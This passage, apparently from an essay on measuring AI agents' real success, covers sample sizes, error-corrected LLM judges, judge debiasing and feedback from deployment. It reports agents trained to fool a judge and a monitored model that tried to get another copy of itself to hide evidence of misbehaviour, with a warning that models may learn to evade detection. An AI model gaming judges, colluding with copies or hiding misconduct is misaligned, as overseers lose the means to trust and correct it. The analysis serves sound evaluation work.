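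If an agent succeeds on half of 32 requests, its true success rate could be anywhere from roughly 33% to 67%, so a ten-point fall from over-optimisation would be hard to detect. Measuring success to within five points takes about 385 requests. Even if all 32 requests fall inside the range used for worst-case training, as many as 9% of all requests could still fall outside it. The reference-set view requires dividing the sample further, because requests used to choose tasks no longer give an independent test.

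A language-model judge can supplement a small sample by scoring many more runs, if the developer corrects for its mistakes. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's error rates in the estimate of the success rate. Suppose a judge passes 90% of successful runs, 20% of failed ones, and 62% of runs overall. The true success rate is then 60%. If training has taught the agent to fool the judge in 40% of failed runs, the same 62% corresponds to a true rate of only 44%. The developer therefore has to measure the error rates again for each version of the agent.

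Correcting a judge on general principles can make it worse. Judges often favour long answers, but *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) finds that removing this preference helps only when the true scores don't share it. On one set of ranked answers, where the reference ranking also favoured longer ones, the judge found 58% of the top two answers before the correction and 52% after it. A developer needs some true scores to tell which case applies.

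**Delayed feedback.** Reports from actual use come from the target itself, so they reveal both missing goals and wrong scores. But they arrive after the failures have affected users, and they include only the failures that somebody noticed. METR's report contains a rare example of this kind of evidence. OpenAI monitored its own staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol and shared incidents it found with METR, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that the monitoring caught such incidents. But it warned that if later models show far fewer, they may have learned to avoid detection, which no test before release could rule out without deep access to a company's internal systems.

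The same applies to a developer who turns users' complaints into training tasks. Complaints may decline because the trained agent does the work better, or because it fails in ways that users are slower to notice. To tell which has happened, the developer can check a random sample of completed requests, including ones that nobody complained about, and keep that sample out of training. The sample still misses some of the target, because people may stop asking for things that the agent does badly.
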